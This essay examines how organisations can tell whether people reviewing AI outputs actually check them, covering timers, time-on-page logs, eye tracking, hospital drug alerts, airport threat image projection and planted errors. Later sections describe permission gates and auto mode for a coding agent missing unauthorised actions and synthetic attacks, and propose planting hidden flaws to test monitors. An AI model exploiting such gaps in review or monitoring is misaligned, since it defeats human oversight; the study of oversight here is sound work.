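The team tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes in which a simulated AI suggested the exit. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. As the mazes became harder, explanations reduced overreliance. They also helped more when they were easier to understand. In a fourth study, overreliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose, which fits the earlier finding that people clicked through fewer bad dialogs when they could lose a bonus. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations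 that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

This account helps explain why making approval harder can achieve so little. The insurer's reviewer can check a draft in three minutes or approve it unread. If a timer makes her wait 15 seconds before approving an unread draft, checking takes 165 seconds longer than approving it unread, instead of 180. Retyping a detail doesn't narrow this gap if she has to do it whether or not she has checked the draft. It only makes approval less attractive relative to rejection, which may lead her to reject more good drafts.

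Suppose the software displayed the relevant policy clause beside the page of the claim file that supports it, so that a check took 30 seconds. She could check all 200 drafts in 100 minutes instead of ten hours and, with one wrong draft in 50, find an error about every 25 minutes instead of every two and a half hours. If she is skipping checks because they aren't worth the effort, this gives her far more reason to check than the timer does.

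Forcing functions fit the same explanation because they stop reviewers from accepting an answer without effort. A reviewer who has had to judge a claim herself has already done most of the work of checking it. But forcing functions require that effort on every draft, good or bad, whereas an easier way to check saves time on all of them.

Other experiments give this some support. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people either a full explanation of an AI's suggestion, a partial one that they had to complete in their heads, or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. People approving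 an agent's actions also caught more of the unsafe ones when the prompt included the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps.

Making AI outputs quicker to check won't necessarily prevent habituation. A reviewer who has seen 1,000 correct clauses beside 1,000 correct pages may stop comparing them, even if each comparison takes only 30 seconds. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall. An AI's claim that "the policy excludes floods" is harder to check, because it sounds just as convincing when the water came from a burst pipe. To spot that mistake, the reviewer needs to see the plumber's report, which the AI may omit if it selects the page she sees.

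## Does time on page show that a reviewer scrutinised the work?

Whichever prompt an organisation uses, it will want evidence that reviewers are checking, and time on page is the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose the insurer's reviewer had one draft letter open for four seconds and the next for four minutes. She almost certainly skipped the first, because four seconds is too short to read a letter. But she may not have checked the second either, since she could have left it open while she did something else.

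### Times too short for a check

Educational researchers have studied very short response times for two decades. When students take a computer-based test that doesn't affect their marks, some of them answer questions faster than they could have read them, which researchers call rapid guessing. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong (2005) set a minimum plausible time for each question and measured a student's effort by the share of questions on which the student took at least that long. Rapid guesses are right about as often as random ones, which is good evidence that the students weren't trying to work out the answers. According to *Rapid‐guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017), very short response times indicate disengagement in both low-stakes and high-stakes tests.

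Students often guess rapidly in high-stakes tests because they are running out of time, whereas in low-stakes tests rapid guesses tend to be scattered throughout. The insurer could look for the same patterns. If four-second approvals cluster in the last hour of the shift, the reviewer probably has too many drafts, but if they occur all day, she has probably stopped reading.

Effort on tests also falls with repetition. In *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (2007), university students took eight tests over four weeks and earned course points for finishing them, however badly they did. They tried harder on a given test, and scored higher, if they took it in the first week. The gap between first-week and fourth-week scores shrank when the scoring accounted for rapid guesses, so part of what looked like lost knowledge was reduced effort. A reviewer whose manager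 counts completed drafts is in much the same position as these students.

To apply the method, the insurer would need a minimum plausible time for each draft. Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 300-word letter takes about 75 seconds to read, not counting time spent on the claim file. If 240 of those words are standard text that the reviewer knows by heart, she could read the rest in 15 seconds. The threshold should therefore depend on how much of the letter is new, and it should be low enough that hardly any honest check would fall below it.

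The best-known case of implausibly short reviews also comes from insurance. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims when the test or procedure wasn't on the company's list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about three years of full-time work at three minutes each.

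Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. Two Cigna members later sued, and The Hospitalist reports that their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure.

An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors were not reading patients' files. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since an algorithm can apply a rule correctly without a doctor's review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. Appeals would have been a weak test of whether he was right, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One person who appealed won after an outside reviewer found that the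 $350 vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover was medically necessary.

A short time on page can also mislead if people check the work before they open the item or after they approve it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying an AI's suggestions, and kept verifying some after accepting them. A programmer can accept a suggestion in two seconds, run it, and undo it if it fails. The insurer's reviewer can't take back a letter that has gone to a customer, so a four-second approval from her is much harder to reconcile with proper checking.

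### Does reading faster mean missing more?

Most review times in a log are neither impossibly short nor suspiciously long. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested whether speed matters in that range. They asked five radiologists to report 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The radiologists had major misses in six of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

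This is evidence that rushing people causes errors, though from very few radiologists. It is less useful for judging a single review. If a manager knows only that a radiologist read a scan at double speed, these figures still imply a 73% chance that the radiologist missed nothing major.

Records from ordinary practice don't show the same pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with reporting errors and 25.0 minutes on those without. The study included only 27 CT examinations, and their times varied widely, so it could have missed a difference of several minutes. In a larger set of brain and spine scans, Ivanovic and colleagues found that errors were associated with longer reading times, busier shifts and weekend work, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

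These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment, which compared scans of similar difficulty. In ordinary practice, difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors, which can hide any benefit of reading slowly. Differences between radiologists also make the comparison harder. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises a review by Muroff and Berlin, who note that slower radiologists often say they are being more careful, implying that faster ones are less careful. They also found that many studies relied on a few radiologists reading a few scans. An organisation's own log has the same weakness as the hospital records, because nobody has matched the items for difficulty or the reviewers for skill.

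The evidence that slower review finds more defects is more consistent in software. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after controlling for developers' ability. A pace of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, but code reviews at that pace still found only a little over half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change from an AI agent would take five hours to review. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which reports a software vendor's own research, sets a looser limit of 500 lines an hour. It also finds that reviewers become less effective when they have more than 200 to 400 lines to review.

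Some of this relationship may arise because finding a defect slows the review, as the reviewer has to work out what is wrong and write a comment. Even a careful reviewer can get through clean code quickly. Some of the longest times in the insurer's log will likewise belong to drafts the reviewer corrected, so her manager should look separately at the times for drafts she approved unchanged.

### Looking without seeing

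A long time on page can mean that the reviewer was reading, daydreaming or away from the screen. Eye tracking removes some of this doubt by recording where reviewers look, but they can look straight at an error without noticing it.

In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist's gaze rested on or near it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers judged too short to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the gaze lasted longer, so they concluded that the radiologist had seen the nodule and decided it was harmless.

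The exact split between the three kinds of error is uncertain. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says that researchers have traditionally thought them about equally common. The 0.6-second cut-off is also crude because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. But that review cites a study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so failing to look explained few of those misses.

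People can look longest at the things they misjudge. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021), a review of 25 eye-tracking studies, cites research in which radiologists looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second. When they looked at a missed nodule at all, they looked for 3.1 seconds on average. By contrast, they made 50% to 80% of their correct decisions about healthy areas within the first second. In one study, every decision to dismiss a spot after more than three seconds was wrong.

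This suggests that such data can be better used to show where a second look is worthwhile than to prove that somebody checked, because a long look may mean that the radiologist was unsure. According to Van De Luecht and Reed, performance improved by 16% when radiologists read an image again with the areas they had dwelt on pointed out to them. The insurer could try something similar by sending a colleague the drafts that its reviewer lingered over and then approved.

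People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% didn't notice it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who ran the experiment, tracked the radiologists' eyes and found that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

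In the insurer's case, looking at the error may be even weaker evidence of scrutiny. A radiologist can in principle recognise a nodule from the image alone, but the insurer's reviewer could look at the sentence about the flood exclusion for a full minute without learning about the burst pipe.

### Time spent on AI output

Recent studies of AI-assisted work also find a weak link between time and scrutiny. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with and once without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. They spent an average of 4.9 seconds longer on an X-ray when a box correctly marked the nodule. The fastest reader was the most likely to go along with the AI, and was right on only 17% of the X-rays where the AI was wrong. The other two were right on 58% to 92% of these,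 depending on the kind of mistake the AI made.

So far this supports using speed as a warning sign, but the fastest reader was even quicker without the boxes, with a median of 4.4 seconds instead of 5.2 on X-rays where the AI was right. Without the boxes, this reader was also right on about 60% of the X-rays where the AI would have misled, and accuracy on those was much lower with them. Where a box correctly marked the nodule, the reader's accuracy was 99% with the boxes and 82% without. A manager could not have guessed either difference from median times less than a second apart. The experiment can't settle much, because it had only three readers, who all saw the boxes in the first round.

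People also slow down when code is labelled as AI-generated. In the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 32 software practitioners looked at four human-written files in which some sections carried that label. The label added up to 60% to the time they spent looking at a section, or 15 seconds for a 25-line piece. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, and closer reading should produce shorter jumps. The researchers put faults in the code but did not count how many were found, so the extra time may have helped in a way that the length of eye movements doesn't capture.

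Khojah and colleagues cite another study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That study measured time spent on the faulty lines, which an organisation can calculate only if it already knows where the faults are. Time on the whole page is a much less specific measure.

An AI's explanation can also lengthen a decision without improving it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to decide when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive, but they were no more accurate. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, with most of the increase on cases where it was wrong.

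In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the mouse and keyboard records of 77 people. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it. In the ranking task, some participants paused for a long time, then typed and deleted a question to the chatbot. This pattern, which a manager might take for careful thought, appeared only in groups of records with high overreliance. Some participants had sensed that something was wrong, asked about it and accepted the reply, and one wrote, "It convinced me." The pattern came from nine people, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

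*TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of time on screen with what people took in. In the study, 62 people wrote an announcement or advertisement with an AI, then answered four-option questions on a total of 1,187 facts from the texts they had just submitted. They answered 74% of the questions correctly.

The team grouped the facts by how long they had been on screen and how actively the writer had worked with them, for example by returning to them or editing them.

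| | Short time on screen | Long time on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Little activity | 67% recognised | 75% recognised |
| Much activity | 72% recognised | 82% recognised |

Time on screen helped people recognise facts, but they still failed to recognise nearly a fifth of those they had seen for longest and worked on most. A model using ordinary measures, such as time on screen, scrolling and clicks, could tell a recognised fact from an unrecognised one 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A model that ignored behaviour and used only the text and its context managed 65%. The full system, which followed each fact through every version of the conversation and draft, reached 81%. Recognising a fact is easier than noticing that it is false, so none of these figures shows how often reviewers catch errors.

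### What happens when a minute becomes compulsory

A worked example shows how much a time can reveal, and how a minimum viewing time changes that. Suppose that 40% of reviews are careful. Of the careful ones, 90% last over a minute, and so do 50% of the careless ones, because people get distracted or answer the phone. In 1,000 reviews, the numbers would be:

| | Over a minute | Under a minute | All reviews |
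|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Careless | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Share that were careful | 55% | 12% | 40% |

Before seeing how long a review took, a manager should put the chance that it was careful at 40%. If it took over a minute, the chance rises to 55% (360 of 660). If it took under a minute, the chance falls to 12% (40 of 340). A short time is stronger evidence than a long one, as in the studies of rapid guessing. But a manager who disciplined people for every review under a minute would still be wrong in 40 of 340 cases.

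The calculation is easier to generalise in odds:

odds after seeing the time = odds before × (share of careful reviews with that time ÷ share of careless reviews with that time)

Before we consider time on page, the odds that a reviewer scrutinised the work are 400 to 600, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.9/0.5 for a review over a minute raises the odds to 1.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.5 for one under a minute lowers them to 0.13.

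Now suppose the insurer disables the approve button for the first minute. All 1,000 reviews, careful or careless, now last over a minute, so the fraction becomes 1/1 and the odds don't change. The chance that a review was careful is back to 40%, the manager's estimate before looking at the log. The new log looks much better than the old one because every review passes, but passing no longer distinguishes careful reviews from careless ones.

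This assumes that the wait doesn't make anybody more careful. Some of the dialog experiments suggest it might. If it did, the share of careful reviews would rise, but the increase wouldn't be visible in the log. The wait would have to make about a quarter of the careless reviews careful for a compulsory minute to be as strong a sign of care as a voluntary one had been.

A measure of care is informative only if careful and careless people score differently on it. A rule that forces everyone to the same score removes that difference immediately, even if nobody cheats. A target that people know about but aren't forced to meet can remove it more slowly. If the insurer kept the button active but told staff to spend a minute on each draft, those who didn't want to read would learn to leave drafts open. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical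 regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

The log would still record exact times, so at first a reviewer who approved draft after draft at 61 seconds would stand out. If her manager complained, though, she could start waiting 70 or 90 seconds. Her current 15-second timer already prevents the four-second approvals that would have given the insurer its best evidence that she wasn't reading.

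A compulsory minimum time per item limits how many items one person can approve, provided that she can't open several at once, though it doesn't make her read them. At a minute each, the Cigna doctor's 121,000 denials would have taken about 2,000 hours, far more than she could have worked in two months. The company would have had to hire more doctors, pay more of the claims or change the process.

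### Scrolling, sources, tests and edits

An organisation could log what reviewers do instead of how long they take. Logged actions vary in what they show and how easily reviewers can fake them.

| Signal | What it can show | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling to the end | The whole text appeared on screen | Spin the mouse wheel |
| Opening a source | The reviewer had the evidence in front of her | Open it and close it |
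| Running tests | The work passed or failed those tests | Run tests that can't fail |
| Editing | The reviewer changed something | Change a comma |

Counting scrolls adds little to time on page as evidence of scrutiny, because a simple count doesn't show why someone scrolled. In Liu's records, people with low overreliance scrolled through the task at the start, apparently to read it, while people with high overreliance scrolled quickly to find a place to copy or paste.

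Whether a reviewer opened the sources is a more promising measure, because many errors are visible only there. In Mei's study, when people chose a wrong answer about their own text with high confidence, they had checked the source about 0.6 times on average before revising that fact, compared with 1.0 times for facts they got right with equal confidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed financial summaries, some with one wrong figure, and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that would reveal it. In the 16 reviews where the error got through, it had never looked up such a line. The link would be weaker for human reviewers, who can open the right page and not take it in. But if the insurer's log showed that nobody had opened the plumber's report, it would be fairly safe to conclude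 that nobody had checked the cause of the damage.

The log would need to record which source the reviewer opened. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers using the original document alone or with additional tools. Those who got an explanation written by a language model relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting the wrong ones. Opening an AI's summary of the claim file would therefore be poor evidence of a check.

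Edits are an ambiguous sign of scrutiny, since some doctors edited AI-drafted messages without correcting the errors. They are some evidence that people know what a text contains. Mei and colleagues found that people recognised 68% of the AI-supplied facts they had never edited, 76% of those edited once and 79% of those edited repeatedly. But a reviewer who checks a perfect draft has no reason to edit it, so a target for edits would penalise her.

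Tests are the hardest signal to fake if someone other than the reviewer writes them, because the result doesn't depend on her attention. They show whether the code works in the cases they cover even if nobody has read it, so they are little evidence of whether the reviewer scrutinised it. One engineer in Khojah's study said he would glance at AI-written code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the tests. A letter refusing a claim can't be tested this way, apart from simple checks on names and sums.

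### The cost of watching reviewers

The signals that predict best also require the most surveillance. Mei's system recorded an average of about 3,500 mouse and keyboard events and 8,200 snapshots of the page's contents per participant, during about 22 minutes of writing. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce around 180,000 snapshots per reviewer, including any customer information on the screen. Eye tracking requires special equipment and calibration, and it can still fail. In Matsumoto's study, one radiologist had no usable eye data for 22 of 96 X-rays in the second round.

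Monitoring may not improve the work either. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it slightly increased stress. Reviewers who know that the software counts opened sources may also open them just to raise the count, which would then lose its value as a signal, just as time on page does. The insurer could reduce both problems by using the logs to examine workloads instead of individuals. If a proper check takes three minutes and the average approval takes 20 seconds, the insurer can tell that most drafts aren't being checked properly without knowing who looked at which sentence.

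Logs can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The ACR Bulletin, a magazine for American radiologists, cites a 2020 report of a $2 million settlement that followed a subpoena for a radiologist's keystroke records, which showed lax reading. An organisation that collects such records to prove that its staff are careful may have to hand them over when they show carelessness, and explain why it did not act on them.

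## Do fewer prompts and planted errors work better than more friction?

An insurer that learns from its logs that most approvals take 20 seconds could add another prompt, or it could interrupt reviewers less often, and only when a draft is likely to be wrong. Hospitals have tried the second approach with drug alerts, partly because clinicians accept fewer reminders when they get more of them per visit.

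### Cutting and ranking hospital alerts

In January 2014 a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those about severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

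To separate the types of alert, the researchers looked at orders that triggered only one.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but staff may not have been paying more attention to them. The researchers couldn't tell severe alerts from intermediate ones in the earlier period. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, the average would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate ones would have raised it to 3.9% without changing anyone's behaviour. Staff didn't accept more of the other types of alert, as they should have if they had become less weary of alerts in general. They cancelled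 175 orders because of an interaction alert, down from 398. Nobody measured whether the cancellations that no longer happened would have prevented harm.

This was a weak test of making prompts rare, though, because one order in six still triggered an alert. Every type of alert also appeared in the same window, font and colour, so someone used to dismissing duplicate-order alerts would know only from an email announcement that the interaction alerts were now the serious ones. Other hospitals' results are no more encouraging. The Baltimore researchers cite two studies in which cutting alerts left the acceptance rate unchanged, and others that found no link between the number of alerts and acceptance.

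A hospital can also keep its less serious alerts but make them look and behave differently from the serious ones, which is called tiering. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the tiered hospital used "hard stops" for these, which block the order, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors paid attention. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and doctors accepted 29% of them with tiers and 10% without. That difference is large, but the two hospitals may have differed in many ways besides tiering.

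*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a review of 39 articles, found less support for tiering. The only alternative to ordinary pop-ups that seemed to raise acceptance was sending alerts to the right person, such as a pharmacist who could then advise the doctor, and only a handful of the studies had tried it. For the insurer, the equivalent would be sending a disputed flood exclusion to a claims specialist instead of showing every reviewer another dialog.

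Hussain and colleagues also show that acceptance rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Three studies measured acceptance both by clicks in the pop-up and by later changes in the patient's chart. Acceptance was 26%, 40% and 18% by clicks, but 41%, 66% and 47% by chart changes. A doctor may dismiss an alert and then lower the dose anyway, so the Baltimore figures, which count clicks, probably understate how often alerts changed a prescription.

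### Severity is not the same as risk

Keeping only the severe alerts works badly if most of them are false alarms. An alert's severity describes how bad a drug interaction would be, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular patient is in danger. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of the alerts. The software searched too long a period for conflicting prescriptions and ignored patients' test results. When pharmacists reviewed the overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

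Screening out unimportant alerts may help more. Slight and colleagues studied practices around Boston that had done this, and doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Even among the doctors who overrode alerts most often, the researchers judged 68% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

Removing alerts also has a drawback, because some of them work. Alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, though ten of the 13 did not report patient outcomes. Replacing pop-ups with notices that don't interrupt staff has a drawback too. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, staff were much more responsive to pop-ups about helping patients stop smoking than to notices that didn't interrupt them.

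### What targeting saves and what it loses

Targeting is still attractive, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an organisation reviews 10,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and its reviewers catch 15% of the errors without a prompt and 25% with a 10-second prompt. If every output carries the prompt, reviewers catch ten more errors and spend an extra 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Now suppose that software can rank the outputs by risk, and that the riskiest 1,000 contain half of the errors.

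| Where the prompt appears | Errors among those outputs | Extra errors caught | Time added | Time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 outputs | 100 | 10 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 2.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 10 | 1 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

Targeting cuts the time spent per caught error to a fifth because errors are five times as common among the outputs it selects. (In the New York emergency departments, where the short wait appeared for every ordering session, the waits added up to about an hour and a half per prevented error.) The whole saving comes from the risk score, as the last row shows. If the score is no better than chance, targeting reduces the time spent and the errors caught by the same proportion, to a tenth, so each catch takes as long as it would without targeting.

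Targeting the prompt loses the five extra errors it would have caught among the other 9,000 outputs. Reviewers may also conclude that an output without a prompt must be safe. If their detection rate on those outputs fell from 15% to 5%, they would miss another five errors, cancelling the targeted prompt's gain. But people have more reason to heed a prompt that precedes an error one time in 20 than one that precedes an error one time in 100. If the targeted prompt raised detection by 20 points instead of ten, it would catch as many extra errors as a prompt on every output, in a tenth of the time. The hospital studies can't show which effect is larger because they measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not how many mistakes got through.

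Prompting for everything doesn't guarantee that people see every prompt either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of the rules covered a whole programming language, which lets the agent run almost anything. These users were choosing which prompts to turn off, probably based on how annoying the prompts were rather than how risky the commands were.

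Claude Code's auto mode replaces these home-made rules with an automated risk score. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a clean comparison, because users had chosen their own mode and a model did the grading. Auto mode also didn't have to be very good to do better than manual approval, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers refused.

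The score still misses some risky actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a considerably larger share of unauthorised actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check edits to files. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and its miss rate on one collection of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An insurer with its own risk score would also have to look for misses, by having someone fully check a random sample of the drafts rated safe.

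### People miss what they rarely see

Targeting also gives reviewers a set of outputs in which errors are less rare, which may help regardless of how they respond to prompts.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

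Researchers have proposed that this happens because people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or stop looking towards the features a target would have. It isn't habituation to a prompt, because the experiments had no prompt, or to the targets, because people respond worst to the targets they see least. All three explanations could apply to the insurer's reviewer, who would still open about 49 sound drafts for every bad one if the company removed her timer, tick-box and dialog.

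More friction doesn't seem to fix people's tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts. One made people wait before answering. Another used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet, but they still didn't search more thoroughly. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't shrink that gap. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

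Taylor and colleagues eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But this method produces a suspect in every image, and the effect returned when other researchers added a second question about whether the suspect was really a target. The insurer might have the same problem if it asked its reviewer to name the weakest sentence in each draft. After 49 drafts in which that sentence was harmless, she could pick out a real error in the fiftieth and still approve it.

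### Making errors less rare

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant more of them. A planted error is a known fault that the organisation adds to the work under review to see whether reviewers catch it. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted errors also help people find real ones.

In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. In one half of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these as a single block in the middle, and half of the displays in the block contained a T. For the other students, the added displays were scattered among the real ones and all contained a T, which a red circle pointed out after each display. Both methods improved detection on the real displays, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

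The later experiments had two targets, a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. When 80% of the planted targets were one letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could be due to chance. An eye tracker showed that this happened because planted targets led people to look first at items resembling the letter they had been finding. They didn't inspect more items.

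So the insurer can't plant wrong sums and expect its reviewer to notice burst pipes. It would need to plant every kind of error that matters, including the kinds that are awkward to make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. Human reviewers may not miss the same things, but planting only wrong statements can't show whether they miss omissions.

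The laboratory experiments also planted targets at a high rate. In the first experiment, plants raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% at the insurer, where four drafts in 200 are wrong, would take about 61 planted drafts a day. That would add nearly a third to the reviewer's work, and she would spend most of her effort correcting letters that would never be sent. It is unclear whether two or three a day would be enough to change how she reads. The laboratory task, spotting a T, is also much simpler than judging a claim.

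### Fake guns at the airport

Airports have used planted errors in ordinary work for years. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener immediately when she spots the fake. Many countries require it. EU rules require screeners who find too few of the fakes to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the fakes.

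Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging, which may have kept them more alert. These results are encouraging because nobody else in this field has tried planted errors on such a scale. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or how many fake threats are needed to produce it.

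Planted errors in AI output have appeared mostly in studies. Anthropic showed its testers a dangerous command, and Biro's doctors edited drafts that contained planted faults. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes making planted errors routine at companies that build the most advanced AI. A company would place flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout its AI agents' work and report the share that neither its automated monitors nor its staff caught.

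That figure describes the whole system, which is what matters to the public, but it can look good even when human review is useless. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its monitors catch 89, and its staff catch one of the other 11. Only 10% get through, yet the staff caught just 9% of the flaws the monitors missed. The company has to report the staff's detection rate separately to show whether they are checking.

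### Three objections to planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, as airport screeners do with some fake threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the doctored images, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag or because no terrorist would put it there (a gun lying on top of a small purse, for example). Such fakes are probably easier to find than real threats, so the hit rate overstates how well screeners find real ones. Screeners might start looking for odd images instead of weapons. But screeners who find more fakes also do better in a separate certification test, so the hit rate does reflect skill. The fakes can be made much more realistic, too. Screeners judged only 8% of the images unrealistic when the software had put the object inside a bag, compared with 65% when it had put it among loose items in a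 tray.

An insurer can avoid most of this by using real mistakes. It can keep every wrong draft that customers or colleagues find, change the names and dates, and show the drafts to other reviewers. These planted drafts contain the kinds of errors the AI makes, written in its style. However, they will underrepresent errors that customers and colleagues miss, so the insurer should add some that an expert has found by checking a random sample from scratch.

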